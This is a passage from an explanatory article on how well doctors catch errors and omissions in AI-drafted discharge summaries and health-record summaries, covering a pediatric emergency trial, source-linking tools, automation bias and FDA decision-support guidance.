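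The mean score for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20, which the researchers considered clinically meaningful. But only ten physicians answered the survey. Burnout scores rose for two of them, and three reported a higher cognitive load. The researchers think the tool helped by giving physicians a structured draft to refine, so they had less to work out from scratch. A draft could leave doctors more attention for checking, but it could also encourage automation bias if they stop thinking through the case themselves.

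### Errors that doctors remove and errors they leave

A better way to measure doctors' vigilance is to find the errors in the original draft and check which remain in the signed document. A trial in a children's emergency department, posted as a medRxiv preprint in October 2026, did this. The figures here come from Yesil (2026), *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*.

The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis included 117 of them, 59 with template documents and 58 with model drafts. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. The table gives the results for two kinds of error.

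| Error in the draft | Found in drafts | Corrected by doctors | Left in the final document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

There were only 22 errors of each kind, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a large difference. The long-run correction rate could plausibly be 60% to 95% for unsupported additions and 11% to 50% for wrong expansions.

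An unsupported addition probably stands out because the doctor doesn't remember it, while a wrong expansion of an abbreviation appears where the doctor expects a medical term. For example, "PE" can mean pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries, or pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Either might look reasonable in a summary about a patient with chest pain, so a doctor who remembers writing "PE" may miss the mistake.

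The trial suggests that doctors and automatic checks may be good at catching the same errors. Doctors corrected 24 of the 44 errors in the table and left 20. If a checker had first removed all 22 unsupported additions, the kind of error that claim-by-claim checks are designed to find, the number left would have fallen only to 16, because doctors caught 18 of those additions themselves. All 16 would be wrong expansions of abbreviations. A checker might miss these too if the record contains only the abbreviation and the judge misreads it in the same way.

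Hospitals therefore need to know how often doctors catch the errors that the checker misses, which may be much less often than they catch errors overall. To measure this, hospitals would have to run the checker on the drafts and compare its flags with the doctors' corrections. Yesil similarly recommends comparing unedited drafts with final records, because counting the words a doctor changed doesn't measure the errors the doctor overlooked.

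The errors left in this trial's final records seem to have done little harm. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 records, and families understood the two kinds of document equally well. But only 58 of the documents were drafted by a model, so the true rate of serious discrepancies in such documents could be as high as about 5%. Children's emergency visits also tend to involve shorter histories than older patients' hospital stays, so a model has less to confuse. Yesil gives no detection rate for omissions.

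### Why omissions are harder to catch

A false statement gives the doctor something to check. If a draft says that the invented patient takes warfarin, the doctor can search for the drug, look at her medication list or ask her. If the draft leaves out her bleed, nothing in it prompts the doctor to look for one. A doctor who already knows about the bleed may notice the omission immediately, but one who doesn't has to find the bleed by reading the record.

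Checking a summary against the record can take hours. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* points out that doctors have to switch repeatedly between screens to review a record. In Patterson and colleagues' 2022 figures, the median emergency patient had 58,662 words of earlier notes. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take nearly four hours, and the residents at NYU Langone had 10 minutes.

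Reading the whole record would also defeat the purpose of the summary, because the doctor could then write one without help. Doctors therefore have to look for gaps selectively. They might check the latest laboratory results, the allergies and the letters from other hospitals, since an omission there is more likely to change treatment than a missing detail from an old progress note.

Older models left out a lot, as GPT-4 did in Kornblith's test on emergency visits. Most of the omissions were in the patient's account of the problem and the physical examination findings, while most of the hallucinations were in the plan. Only three errors scored 4 or more out of 7 for potential harm, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

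As models improve, doctors may introduce some omissions when they edit the drafts. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues asked six emergency physicians at a South Korean hospital to write notes for 50 cases, both manually and by editing a model's draft. The unedited drafts averaged 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, the edited drafts 4.23 and the manual notes 4.03, according to JUCM, an urgent care publication.

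The loss from editing was small, and some of the deleted details may have been unnecessary to the emergency doctor. But they may matter to the doctor who sees the patient next. A hospital could ask doctors to confirm before they delete an allergy or a change of medication from a draft, without interrupting other edits.

### Links from each statement to its source

After the NYU Langone study, the hospital and Epic added a link from every fact in a generated summary to the note it came from. These links should save a lot of time. Clinicians who checked statements for the VeriFact study by searching the notes took about two and a half minutes per statement. At that rate, checking a summary with 60 claims would take two and a half hours, but it would take ten minutes if a link reduced each check to ten seconds.

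How much a link helps depends on the error. The table shows what a doctor would find for several possible errors in a summary of the invented patient's record.

| Error | What the doctor finds |
|---|---|
| The draft says she has diabetes, which the model invented | No link, or a note that does not mention diabetes |
| The draft expands an abbreviation wrongly | The abbreviation, whose meaning the doctor must work out from the context |
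| The draft puts her bleed before the start of warfarin | Sources for both events, with dates that reveal the mistake |
| The draft says she takes warfarin | The June note, which says the same |
| The draft leaves out her eGFR of 28 | Nothing, because there is no sentence to link from |

Links could increase automation bias. A doctor who follows the first five links and finds them all correct may not open the sixth. Others may open none and assume a statement is true because it has a link. A hospital could check for this by logging how often doctors open links and placing a few known errors in practice drafts.

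Neither Small and colleagues nor Becker's Hospital Review reports a measured effect of the links. NYU Langone plans a randomised trial in which only some clinicians will have the summary tool, with note quality and time spent charting as the outcomes. That would test the whole tool, but to measure the links' effect, the hospital would have to give some clinicians the same drafts without links and compare how many errors each group leaves in.

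The Stanford results fit the idea that citations help most against invented statements. The drafts had citations, and physicians reported hallucinations in only 2% of them but omissions in 25%. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro may produce few hallucinations when given the notes, even without citations, and the figures do not separate the effect of the citations from that of the model.

Catching omissions requires a different tool, one that starts from the record and shows the doctor what the summary leaves out. It could list recent abnormal results, allergies, stopped drugs and outside letters that no sentence in the summary cites. The doctor could then click on an entry such as "eGFR 28, not mentioned". The list would have to be selective, because the Epic tool that Yesil Science describes used 5.8% of the notes, and a list of every note it didn't use would contain nearly the whole record.

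A better drafting process can also reduce the omissions that reach the doctor. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* compared Stanford's workflow with a single prompt by measuring how many key facts each summary included. The workflow scored higher with every model in the comparison, though it cost more to run.

### What the FDA expects a doctor to be able to review

A doctor's ability to check software also affects how the FDA regulates it. Under US law, software that supports medical decisions does not count as a medical device, and so avoids the FDA's device requirements, if it meets four criteria. One is that the software is intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient.

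The FDA explains how it interprets this in non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026. It recommends that developers identify the information the software uses and describe in plain language how the software works and how they validated it. It also recommends that the output show the doctor what is unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted data. In one example, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record.

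Software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. It lists "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" among the functions that can qualify as decision support and avoid regulation as devices if they meet all four criteria. Its examples are programs that recommend assessments before discharge or gather care instructions, not models that write an account of the whole stay.

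The criterion concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, not how many errors they catch. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it sets no minimum detection rate. A tool could therefore give doctors everything they need to check an abbreviation, and they could still miss most of the wrong expansions, as doctors did in the children's emergency department.

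The recommendation to show missing data helps when the software's designers know which data to expect. A program that recommends doses of anticoagulants can require a recent eGFR and warn the doctor if there isn't one. It cannot give the same warning about the letter describing the invented patient's bleed, because nothing at her own hospital indicates that the letter exists.
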